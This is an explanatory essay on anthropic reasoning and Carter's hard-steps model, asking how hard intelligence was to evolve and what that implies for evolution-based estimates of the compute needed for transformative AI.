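# How hard was intelligence to evolve? Observation selection effects, hard-steps models and evolution-based compute estimates

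## Why our own existence says little about how hard intelligence was to evolve

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once, on Earth, after roughly four billion years of life. Biologists, astronomers and philosophers have long disputed how likely that was. Some think a planet with oceans and a few billion years will usually produce a species capable of science, while others think Earth had an extraordinary run of luck. The answer affects how many civilizations astronomers should expect to find elsewhere. It also affects some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because several forecasters have used the evolution of the brain to estimate how much computation it takes to produce a mind.

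Anyone who studies how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve. This creates an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can come only from places where an observer exists to collect it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduces the idea in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* with a fishing example that he credits to the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net sampled the pond at random, the catch would be good evidence that the pond holds few small fish. If small fish slip through the mesh, the catch is no evidence about them. The observer's own existence filters the evidence about intelligence in the same way, because planets where no observer evolved never enter the sample.

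Writers on this question define "intelligence" differently. The cosmologist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, meant a scientific civilization like our present one. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that later writers have meant *Homo sapiens*, or any species that builds radio telescopes. The choice matters little for the selection effect, because beings who fit any of these definitions could wonder how they came about.

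### A short chronology

Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, and its oceans formed within the first few hundred million years. Life seems to have followed quickly. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates the microbe from which all living things descend to about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. It uses a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences between living species into elapsed time. Estimates for the earliest traces of life in rocks range from about 3.5 to 4.1 billion years ago, depending on which traces a geologist accepts, and Westall (2025) cautions in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that non-biological influences can make such traces harder to interpret.

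Complex cells, or eukaryotes, took much longer. They keep their DNA in a nucleus and get most of their energy from mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Every animal, plant and fungus is made of them. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) found that their features evolved over more than a billion years, between about 3.0 and 1.7 billion years ago, and that the partnership with the bacteria that became mitochondria had probably begun by 2.2 billion years ago. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* (Sandin, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) dates the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes to about 1.775 billion years ago, close to the age of the oldest unambiguous eukaryotic fossils. Accepting one disputed fossil would push the ancestor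 back to roughly 2.05 billion years ago.

Animals, and with them the first neurons, appeared about 600 million years ago, the rough figure Ajeya Cotra uses in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). (TAI is "transformative AI", systems powerful enough to remake the world economy.) The human and chimpanzee lines split some 6 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago.

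The Sun brightens as it ages, and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) assumes that complex life has another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years before rising heat makes Earth uninhabitable for it. Mills and colleagues cite models that give 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Earth's habitable window, the total time during which the planet can support the evolution of observers, is about 5 or 6 billion years, counting from the first oceans. Humans appeared after roughly three quarters or four fifths of that time had passed.

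### The naive inference

Natural selection has no foresight and was not directed at intelligence, yet it produced intelligence on Earth in about four billion years. This alone is weak evidence that intelligence is not very hard to produce, or that engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace this argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1976 compared AI researchers with the pioneers of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people mastered it. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a tidier version in 2010: evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it before long. When Shulman and Bostrom spelled out the steps, they found that the argument depends heavily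 on an extra premise, that if evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom use two hypotheses to show what is wrong with that premise. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Under either hypothesis, a newly evolved civilization looking into its own past would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its planet.

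The vocabulary of probability makes the failure precise. A *prior* is the confidence someone has in a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. A *likelihood* is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. Bayesian updating, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, combines the two. For a pair of rival hypotheses the rule is

new odds = prior odds × (likelihood under one hypothesis ÷ likelihood under the other).

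Suppose someone gives the two hypotheses even odds and takes "most planets" to mean nine in ten. If an astronomer picked a planet with life at random, the probability of finding intelligence on it would be 0.9 under Non-hard Intelligence and 10^-1000 under Hard Intelligence. Finding it would shift the odds to about 9 × 10^999 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. The naive inference treats Earth as if it had been picked at random in this way.

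But nobody chose Earth at random. People examined it first because they live on it, and they could live only on a planet where intelligence had evolved. Under Carter's rule, a likelihood must take into account everything that had to be true for the observation to happen. The probability of finding intelligence in one's own planet's past is therefore 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

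Carter illustrates the point with a barn that is losing wheat. The farmer suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. This isn't evidence against rats, because the trap is too small to hold one. Carter adds that finding life on a second, randomly selected habitable planet would be evidence that life is common, whereas life on Earth is not. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had made the same complaint in 1981 and suggested calling the mistake "the statistical fallacy".

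More evidence of the same kind would not help. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* describes a hypothetical telepath who can ask every intelligent being in the cosmos whether intelligence evolved on its planet. They would all answer yes. Their answers would reveal nothing about how often evolution produces intelligence unless the telepath also knew how many beings had replied or how many planets there were in total.

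None of this changes the prior. A biologist who had independent reasons to put the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence can keep those odds, but the existence of humans is not a further reason for them.

The cancellation holds only if both hypotheses make it likely that intelligence arises somewhere. That is a demanding requirement when the odds per planet are as low as 1 in 10^1000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote an estimate that there would be other civilizations in the observable universe if the odds per habitable planet were better than about 1 in 10^24, which implies roughly 10^24 habitable planets. If no other planets existed, the expected number of civilizations under Hard Intelligence would be about 10^-976, and the existence of even one would count overwhelmingly against the hypothesis. Hard Intelligence remains viable only if the universe is vastly larger than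 the part we can observe, perhaps infinite, as Carter supposed. Milder versions of the hypothesis don't require such a large universe. If intelligence arose on one planet in a billion, a universe with 10^24 habitable planets would still contain many civilizations, and each would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

Some philosophers reject the cancellation. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* names Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White, who hold that we need to explain why intelligence evolved on *this* planet, and that this planet was more likely to succeed if success is common. Bostrom thinks this misdescribes the evidence. A related disagreement is over whether one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Under the Self-Indication Assumption it does, but under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, on its own, it does not.

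### What the selection effect leaves standing

Observers will always find that everything necessary for their existence has happened, however unlikely it was. According to Shulman and Bostrom, this could hide great luck in the origin of life, of complex cells or of nervous systems, and even in the layout of the Solar System. Three kinds of evidence are still at least partly informative: the timing of the transitions, traits that arose outside the human lineage, and facts about the wider universe.

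The timing of evolution on Earth can still be evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, because the selection effect guarantees only that the necessary transitions happened before the habitable window closed. The usual analysis divides these necessary transitions into easy and hard steps. An easy step would normally happen well within the time available. A hard step has an expected waiting time, once its prerequisites are in place, much longer than the time available, so that, as Carter put it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), most planets will never complete it. If every step had been easy, one might expect observers to appear early in a planet's life. They appeared late on Earth, and Carter took this as a sign that intelligence normally needs far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun allows. Mills and colleagues propose instead that there were no hard steps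 and that evolution had to wait for the oceans and atmosphere to become suitable.

Traits outside the human lineage are informative because human beings could exist without them. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, which bats use to navigate in the dark. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Observers could find themselves on a planet without echolocation, so the likelihoods of finding it on Earth are 0.01 and 1, and finding it moves the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of its being common. The same reasoning applies to the intelligence of octopuses and crows, whose ancestors split from the human line hundreds of millions of years ago. It also makes Moravec's argument stronger than one based only on human beings, since he gave great weight to animals that became intelligent separately.

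Nobody has found another civilization elsewhere in the universe. Mills and colleagues note that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in roughly 100 million years, about a hundredth of the galaxy's age, which has led some writers to infer that spacefaring species must be very rare. Many of the astronomers who search for other civilizations are unconvinced, because they have covered so little of the sky and so few of the possible signals.

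### Why it matters for estimates of compute

Researchers use FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, to measure the total computation, or "compute", that goes into building an AI system. Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the compute needed for transformative AI by setting it equal to the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, which she puts at roughly 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that the brain serves as a proof of concept, because whatever amount of computation went into "training" it must be enough to train a general intelligence.

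Evolution on Earth produced human-level intelligence once. Whether one planet's worth of search would normally be enough depends on the success probability, *p*, the chance that an Earth-like planet produces human-level intelligence within its habitable window. If *p* is close to 1, a repeat of Earth's history would usually succeed, and one planet's worth of search is a fair measure of the task. If *p* is one in a thousand, evolution needs about a thousand planets for each success, and an estimate based on Earth alone is about a thousand times too low. At *p* = 10^-1000, no conceivable computer could run the search, so Shulman and Bostrom treat the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve as a premise the whole argument needs.

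The size of any correction also depends on which steps were improbable. The evolution anchor starts counting at the first neurons, and engineers do not have to reinvent the living cell. If the improbable step was the origin of life or of complex cells, most planets would fail to produce intelligence, but the compute needed to find it from the first neurons onward could still be about what Earth's history suggests. If there were improbable steps within the last 600 million years, the estimate would need a much larger upward correction.

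## Choosing a rule for reasoning from one's own existence

Any estimate of the success probability *p* depends partly on whether the fact that people exist is, by itself, a reason to favour hypotheses on which there are many observers. This question is outside biology. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for answering it, and the rules' results for Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ by a factor of about 10^1000.

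Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each person should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in their reference class, such as humans or all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Shulman explains in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that SSA concerns the proportion of observers who have one's experiences, while SIA concerns the number of such observers. Shulman and Bostrom apply SIA together with SSA and call the combination SIA.

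### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a separate room, numbered from 1, and cannot see or talk to anyone else. One of them knows the set-up and discovers that their room number is 10 or lower. How should that person think the coin landed?

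Under SSA, with everyone God creates in the reference class, the odds are even before the person sees the number. On either outcome, every member of the class is in a room with an unknown number, so the person has learned nothing that separates heads from tails. Seeing a low number favors heads, because all ten people have a low number on heads but only ten in a thousand do on tails. The likelihoods are 1 and 0.01, so the odds move to 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.

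Someone who uses SIA starts out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would create 100 times as many people. Seeing the low number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor of 100, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

Both rules therefore require surprising confidence about a fair coin, SSA after the person sees the number and SIA before.

The SSA result also depends on who belongs to the reference class. If the class contains only people who have found a low number on the door, then all its members have low numbers on either outcome, and the odds never leave even. SIA does not have this sensitivity, for a reason that the statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, sets out in a line of algebra. Let C be the number of observers in the reference class if a hypothesis is true, and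 D the number who have exactly one's own evidence. SSA gives a likelihood of D/C. SIA multiplies the prior by C. The product is

C × (D/C) = D,

so C drops out, provided the class is broad enough to include everyone with that evidence. In God's Coin Toss, D is ten on heads and ten on tails.

### Easy and hard intelligence under each rule

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA reproduces the cancellation Carter argued for, because every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved.

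That holds only if observers were likely to arise somewhere, and Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculated where it breaks down. Suppose the universe has N suitable sites, each with a chance q of producing observers. The likelihood of any value of q is then proportional to

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With a million sites, this probability is almost exactly 1 if q is one in a thousand, 0.63 if q is one in a million, and 0.001 if q is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of q well below 1/N, but it barely distinguishes between values above 1/N. If there are 10^24 habitable planets, a success rate of one in a trillion fits our existence as well as one in two.

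Someone using SSA needs evidence from timing and from traits that evolved outside the human lineage to get any further. Shulman applies a version of the rule in which Earth is a random draw from planets with civilizations, and concludes that this evidence shifts the odds, though not by extreme amounts. Two people who start with very different views about how hard intelligence is to evolve can still disagree after seeing it.

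Under SIA, our existence alone is strong evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. If nearly every planet with life produces intelligence, there are about 10^1000 times as many civilizations as there would be if only 1 in 10^1000 did, and SIA raises the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by that factor. This in effect restores the naive inference. Shulman and Bostrom point out that contrary evidence would then matter very little. If biologists found evidence that favored Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion, the odds against it would still be about 10^976 to 1. Shulman calls this almost an a priori argument.

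The size of the boost depends on the rival hypothesis. Against the view that one planet in a million evolves intelligence, the boost is only a factor of about a million, which very good biological evidence could in principle outweigh.

### How far the SIA boost goes

Under SIA, we count observers in our situation, which includes having evolved late, about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, there would be more civilizations overall, but fewer would have evolved as late as we did.

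A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Suppose intelligence requires a single event with a constant chance per year and an expected waiting time of τ billion years. The share of planets on which it happens at about 4.5 billion years is proportional to

(1/τ) × e^(−4.5/τ).

This share is largest when τ is 4.5 billion years. It falls by a factor of about 800 if τ is ten times shorter, but by a factor of only 4 if τ is ten times longer and about 37 if τ is a hundred times longer. At the peak, about 70 per cent of planets would evolve intelligence within 5.5 billion years. SIA therefore counts heavily against intelligence being very easy to evolve. The penalty for difficulty grows more gradually, though it is still overwhelming at odds of 1 in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion without the model. They argue that SIA seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, with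 intelligence typically taking several billion years and arising on many life-bearing planets but not all of them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes a further constraint, which is that a crowded universe seems to contradict the empty sky unless something suppresses observers.

The possibility of simulated observers changes the calculation again. According to the simulation argument, if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilizations might run so many that simulated people with our experiences would vastly outnumber people on real planets. Under SIA, doubting these assumptions is not enough to set the argument aside as it normally would be, because SIA multiplies even a small initial credence in the simulation scenario by the enormous number of simulated observers, making that scenario dominate the calculation.

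On that picture, the number of observers like us depends mainly on how much of the universe's matter and energy civilizations use for computing. Once civilizations are common enough to claim most of it, making intelligence easier to evolve adds almost no more observers, so the boost levels off. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with it being so rare that most of those resources go unused.

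### Conditioning on everything one knows

Neal regards both SSA and SIA as ad hoc and proposes replacing them with full non-indexical conditioning. Under this method, a reasoner conditions on all available evidence, including every personal memory, but leaves out the "indexical" fact that these memories are their own. The evidence is then that someone, somewhere, has exactly this set of memories.

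Neal's method usually gives the same answers as SIA. Suppose that each observer has a tiny chance ε of having exactly these memories. If there are M observers, the probability that at least one of them does is about M × ε, as long as that product is small, so doubling the number of observers roughly doubles the probability. Neal's method therefore also strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, with a similar limit. In a model where other species could colonize Earth or make themselves known to us, Neal finds that the existence of someone like us is most probable when the expected number of such species is about one.

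Neal defends this kind of reasoning with an example without gods or memory loss. A sailor has a partner in each of two ports. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman, and if it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not yet read. You are his child, and neither you nor your mother has seen the guidebook. What is the probability that you are his only child? Your mother was certain to have a child if the coin landed tails and had a one-in-two chance if it landed heads, so the answer is 1/3. Your mother would reason the same way. SSA, applied only to the sailor's children, gives 1/2.

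The methods give different answers in universes so large that duplicates of a person become likely. Neal estimates that if each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stored a single bit, there would be about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. Hard Intelligence requires something like 10^1000 life-bearing planets, far too few to make duplicates likely. In an infinite universe, however, someone with one's exact memories is certain to exist whether intelligence is easy or hard, so Neal's method no longer favours either.

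### The presumptuous philosopher and infinite worlds

The best-known objection to SIA, which also applies to Neal's method, is that it supports the reasoning of a "presumptuous philosopher", which most people find absurd. In this thought experiment, physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely.

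Brewer and colleagues give a version about the origin of life, in which Alice has always lived in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She starts with equal credence in each order of magnitude for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Using Neal's method, she concludes from her own existence, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that this chance is above one in a thousand.

Neal replies that the objection conflates theories about how large the universe is with theories about how densely observers occur in it. The difficulty of evolving intelligence affects density, and Neal thinks the supposedly presumptuous answer is right for theories of that kind. Neal's example is a theory from the 1980s on which Earth-like planets can form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone holds 1 per cent of the stars, and an initially equally plausible rival theory allows such planets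 everywhere. Someone using SIA divides the odds of the zone theory by 100, because it implies fewer observers. Astronomers then find that the Sun lies in the zone. This was certain under the zone theory and had a 1 per cent chance under the rival, so the odds return to even. Someone using SSA starts at even odds and ends at 100 to 1 for the zone theory.

To decide who is right, Neal imagines that every star also has a few intelligent beings living in its atmosphere, whichever theory about planets is true. Those in the Sun learn that their star has a planet with people on it, which counts 100 to 1 against the zone theory. Then they learn that the Sun is in the zone, which cancels the first update. They finish at even odds, like the people who used SIA. This seems correct, just as finding a fish in a lake already known to be acidic is no evidence that the species lives only in acidic lakes.

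A defender of SSA can reach the same conclusions as the star-beings by putting both kinds of observer in one reference class. But the conclusion about planets then depends on how many star-beings there are, which should be irrelevant. Neal has no comparable argument for theories that imply universes of different sizes, and doubts that anyone has a sound basis for their prior probabilities.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, uses ordinary statistics to argue against SIA. If a forest contains a pack of five wolves and a pack of ten, a wolf seen at random is twice as likely to come from the larger pack. But if the forest contains only one pack, equally likely to have five or ten members, and someone was always going to show you a wolf, you learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing it. Burock argues that SIA uses the weighting that suits the forest with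 two packs, but that rival theories of the universe are like the forest with one.

Whether that settles the matter depends on whether one was always going to exist. In a different analogy from Shulman, a radio station tosses a coin and phones one random number on heads or a hundred on tails. Anyone who gets a call should favour tails by 100 to 1, because any given person is 100 times as likely to be called on tails. Someone who thinks existing is like getting a call will accept SIA. If existing is more like being shown a wolf by prior arrangement, it gives no reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Neither analogy proves which view is right, since no known process selects who gets to exist.

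Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Shulman and Bostrom observe that some defenders of SIA may accept this. Neal suggests ignoring infinity for now, because the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one is unlikely to matter for questions about our own neighbourhood. That is a reasonable working policy, but it leaves the problem unsolved. SSA also has trouble with infinite worlds, because a random draw from infinitely many observers requires an additional rule for comparing infinite groups.

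### Reference classes and the Doomsday argument

The standard objection to SSA is that nothing in the world determines the reference class. Neal argues that choosing one is at most an ethical judgement about who counts, and that such a judgement shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about facts.

Brewer and colleagues reply that the problem comes from thinking in population sizes instead of proportions. The Welsh share of the world's population equals the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the world's. Being born in Wales is evidence about all three proportions. Moving from a British reference class to a global one changes which proportions appear in the calculation but does not produce a contradiction, and the class only has to be large enough to include everyone the question is about.

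This reply is less reassuring for the evolution of intelligence, where the choice of reference class changes the conclusion. If the class contains only beings with human-level intelligence, SSA leaves the odds of Hard Intelligence unchanged. If it also includes every animal with some form of experience, almost none of its members would be as intelligent as humans under Hard Intelligence, so finding oneself human would be strong evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, much as it is under SIA. Brewer and colleagues accept this type of inference when they say that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings. Anyone who uses SSA to conclude that the odds are unchanged therefore has to justify excluding other animals from the class.

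SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument, as Bostrom (2001) argues in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. In Neal's example, roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far, and the eventual total is equally likely to be 10^11, if humanity dies out soon, or 10^14, if it colonizes the galaxy. A random human has a 1 in 10^11 chance of holding any particular place in the birth order in the first case and a 1 in 10^14 chance in the second. Knowing one's own place therefore shifts the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of early extinction. The same reasoning applies to a low room number in God's Coin Toss, and SIA cancels the shift in both cases.

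Neal thinks the conclusion must be wrong. If archaeologists discovered that an extra 10^11 people had lived in ancient China, the odds of humanity colonizing the galaxy would roughly double under SSA, and it is hard to see why such a discovery should affect them. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) uses this point to argue for SIA, claiming that every other view must accept the Doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

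Brewer and colleagues do accept it. They add a second condition to Neal's method, requiring that the observer not only exist but also be the one selected from the population, and call the result full indexical conditioning. A larger number of observers makes it more likely that Alice exists but less likely that she is the one selected, and the two effects cancel. This removes Alice's presumptuous conclusion about life but brings back the Doomsday shift. Their reply to the odd cases is that all statistical methods mislead people with unusual data. With a simple prior, someone born in Monaco who knew nothing about other countries would assign a probability of 3/4 to Monaco having more people than the United States. In practice, such a person has better evidence that easily outweighs an effect of this size.

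### Where the dispute stands

Recent work has not reconciled the two camps. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that nobody could observe a lifeless world but denies that this alone prevents life's existence from being evidence. *Against Self-Location* (2024) questions whether there is any correct way to spread credence over the universes compatible with our existence. On that view, Carter is still right that observers must find themselves in a universe that permits them, but neither SSA nor SIA is rationally required.

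The fossil record matters even to someone unsure which rule is right. Under SSA, it can substantially change the conclusion about how hard intelligence was to evolve, while under SIA it mostly helps determine how far from very easy that evolution could have been.

| Rule | Verdict on difficulty from existence alone | Evidence that can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings | None, if observers were likely to arise somewhere | Timing of the transitions; traits outside the human lineage |
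| SIA | Favours easy intelligence, by up to 10^1000 to 1 | Late arrival and the empty sky count against very easy intelligence; almost nothing could revive Hard Intelligence |
| Neal's conditioning | Same as SIA, unless the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of us | Same as SIA |
| Full indexical conditioning (Brewer and colleagues) | Counts only against chances below about 1 in the number of suitable sites | Same as SSA |

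## Deriving what the hard-steps model predicts

Someone who reasons by SSA learns almost nothing from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, but can still learn something from when it evolved. In 1983 Carter compared the time evolution had taken to produce a scientific civilization, about 4 billion years, with the time a star like the Sun burns hydrogen steadily, about 10 billion. He thought their agreement to within a factor of two or so needed an explanation, because nothing obvious connects them. The Sun's lifetime depends on the weakness of gravity, while the pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things.

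### Three possibilities for the expected time

The expected time is the average time a planet like Earth would take to produce intelligence if it could stay habitable forever. Biologists cannot calculate it from first principles. It could be much shorter than the lifetime of a star, about the same, or much longer.

Carter set aside the middle possibility in advance because two unrelated quantities that could each have almost any size are unlikely to be nearly equal. He would take that possibility seriously only if the evidence ruled out the other two.

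If the expected time were very short, say 50 million years, humans should have appeared early in Earth's history, and Carter could think of no particular reason for a delay of 4 billion years.

If the expected time for intelligence to evolve were very long, most planets would become uninhabitable before it evolved. On the few where it evolved in time, it would rarely evolve extremely early. A typical civilization would therefore appear after a good part of its star's life had passed, as ours did. Carter concluded that the expected time is probably much longer than the Sun's lifetime, and that civilizations are very rare.

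The cut-off at the end of a star's life only removes from the sample the planets where intelligence would have evolved too late. When Carter presented the argument, the astronomer W. H. McCrea remarked that evolution almost seemed to have to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter answered that the future cut-off had played no part in our development. In an imaginary universe where stars never failed, nearly all civilizations would arise much later than ours did, but a few would still arise as early.

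### The premise that does the work

Shulman and Bostrom restate Carter's argument to make its main assumption explicit. The argument requires a very broad prior over the expected time for intelligence to evolve, with little of the probability between 1 and 10 billion years and most of it far above or below that range.

Suppose intelligence requires one chance event, the habitable window is 5.5 billion years, and humans arrived when 80 per cent of it had passed. Among planets where intelligence evolves within the window, an arrival at that point is only 0.3 per cent as likely if the event's expected time is a tenth of the window as it is if the expected time is vastly longer. The date is therefore strong evidence against very easy intelligence. But if the expected time equals the window, the figure is 71 per cent. The date barely distinguishes an expected time about as long as the window from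 one a trillion times longer, so their relative probability depends mostly on the prior.

Suppose someone spreads their credence about the expected time evenly over every order of magnitude from 100,000 years to 10^15 years. Before looking at the date, they give a 43 per cent chance that the expected time is more than ten times the window, in which case fewer than one planet in ten succeeds. After looking, they give about 78 per cent. If their prior had run up to 10^25 years, they would end up at about 92 per cent. A biologist who was already confident that the expected time lay between 100 million and 100 billion years would end up at only about 18 per cent.

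Carter's argument that intelligence is rare therefore depends on how uncertain we are about the expected time for it to evolve. The argument is good if nobody knows that time to within dozens of orders of magnitude, but it loses most of its force if biology can narrow the range to a few billion years either way. It also depends on using SSA instead of SIA.

### Why evolution might have to wait for luck

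Natural selection can work fast. Carter estimated that even a modest advantage of around 1 per cent per generation could cause major changes in a human-sized population within a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years. If selection had steadily favoured progress towards a scientific civilization, one could have appeared tens of thousands of times sooner than it did. But selection favours whatever is useful at the moment, and surroundings keep changing, so a lineage may wait a very long time for conditions that favour a particular advance.

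Carter modelled each advance as having a constant chance of happening per unit of time, and used eyes, wings and wheels to show how much the chances could differ. Even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere, so eyes should evolve quickly. A rudimentary wing is usually a burden, and flight evolved in only a few lineages. As far as Carter knew, no organism had evolved a freely turning wheel, so the waiting time for one could be far longer than the age of the Earth.

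The resulting model has *n* hard steps that must happen in order. Once the previous step is complete, each step has a constant probability of happening per unit of time, and evolution never loses a completed step. Easy steps can be left out for now.

### The chance of success

Start with one step whose expected waiting time is τ. The chance that it has happened by time *t* is

1 − e^(−t/τ) ≈ t/τ,

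and the approximation is good when *t* is much smaller than τ. With a waiting time of 100 billion years and a window of 5.5 billion, the exact answer is 5.35 per cent and the approximate one 5.5 per cent. Within the window, the step is also almost equally likely to happen at any moment. The planet sees only the beginning of a very long wait, and the beginning is nearly flat.

Now add a second step. Draw a graph with the time taken by the first step along one axis and the time taken by the second along the other. Because both distributions are nearly flat, every point near the corner of the graph is about equally likely, with a density of 1/(τ₁ × τ₂). The planet succeeds if the two times add up to less than *T*. The points that satisfy this condition form a triangle with an area of T²/2, so the chance of success is about T²/(2 × τ₁ × τ₂). With three steps the triangle becomes a pyramid with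 a volume of T³/6, and the general result is

p ≈ T^n / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ),

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

If three hard steps have expected waiting times of 50, 100 and 500 billion years, the probability *p* of completing them all in 5.5 billion years is about 1 in 90,000. Making the last step's expected waiting time a million times longer makes *p* a million times smaller.

The n! is there because the steps must happen in order. Carter's original calculation left it out because, for simplicity, it treated the steps as independent. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* points out that this overestimates the chance of success if each step needs the one before it. With six steps the overestimate is a factor of 720, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the waiting times. Carter noted that ten steps, each with an expected time a hundred times the star's life, would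 give odds of about 1 in 10^20, low enough that we would be alone in the visible universe. A single step would leave us alone in the galaxy if its expected time were more than 10^10 times the star's life.

### The dates on planets that succeed

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so the useful predictions concern the dates on planets that do succeed. The chance of finishing by time *t* is proportional to t^n and the chance of finishing by the end of the window is proportional to T^n, with the same constants in front. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a successful planet had finished by time *t*:

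(t/T)^n.

All the waiting times have cancelled. The average arrival time that follows from this expression is

T × n/(n + 1),

and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* gives the average date of step number *r* as

T × r/(n + 1).

On successful planets, the dates of the hard steps are distributed like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each piece has the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1). The last piece is the time between the arrival of intelligence and the end of the window, so the average time left over equals the average gap between steps.

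With four hard steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, the steps fall on average at 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, leaving 1.1 billion years after the last step. This is close to what people think happened on Earth, which explains much of the model's appeal.

But the model predicts roughly even spacing only as an average over many planets, and our data come from only one, Earth. The gaps on a single planet would be much less even. With four steps, the standard deviation of each gap is about 0.9 billion years, nearly as large as the average gap, and one gap in five is shorter than 300 million years.

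### Hanson's locks

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, explains the cancellation with a puzzle about burglary. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Roughly one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes, on average, in the attempts that do:

| Lock | Expected time without a deadline (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
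|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about as long as they normally would. The fourth and fifth take the same time, although one is ten times harder, because an attempt that spends longer on either fails and drops out of the sample. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would still take an average of 0.2 to 0.3 hours in successful attempts.

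Someone who saw only the times from successful attempts could therefore guess that a few of the locks were hard, but could not tell which was the hardest or by how much. Similarly, the dates in the fossil record contain information about *n* but almost none about *p*. If complex cells and animals each took a billion years to appear, one could still have been a trillion times less likely than the other.

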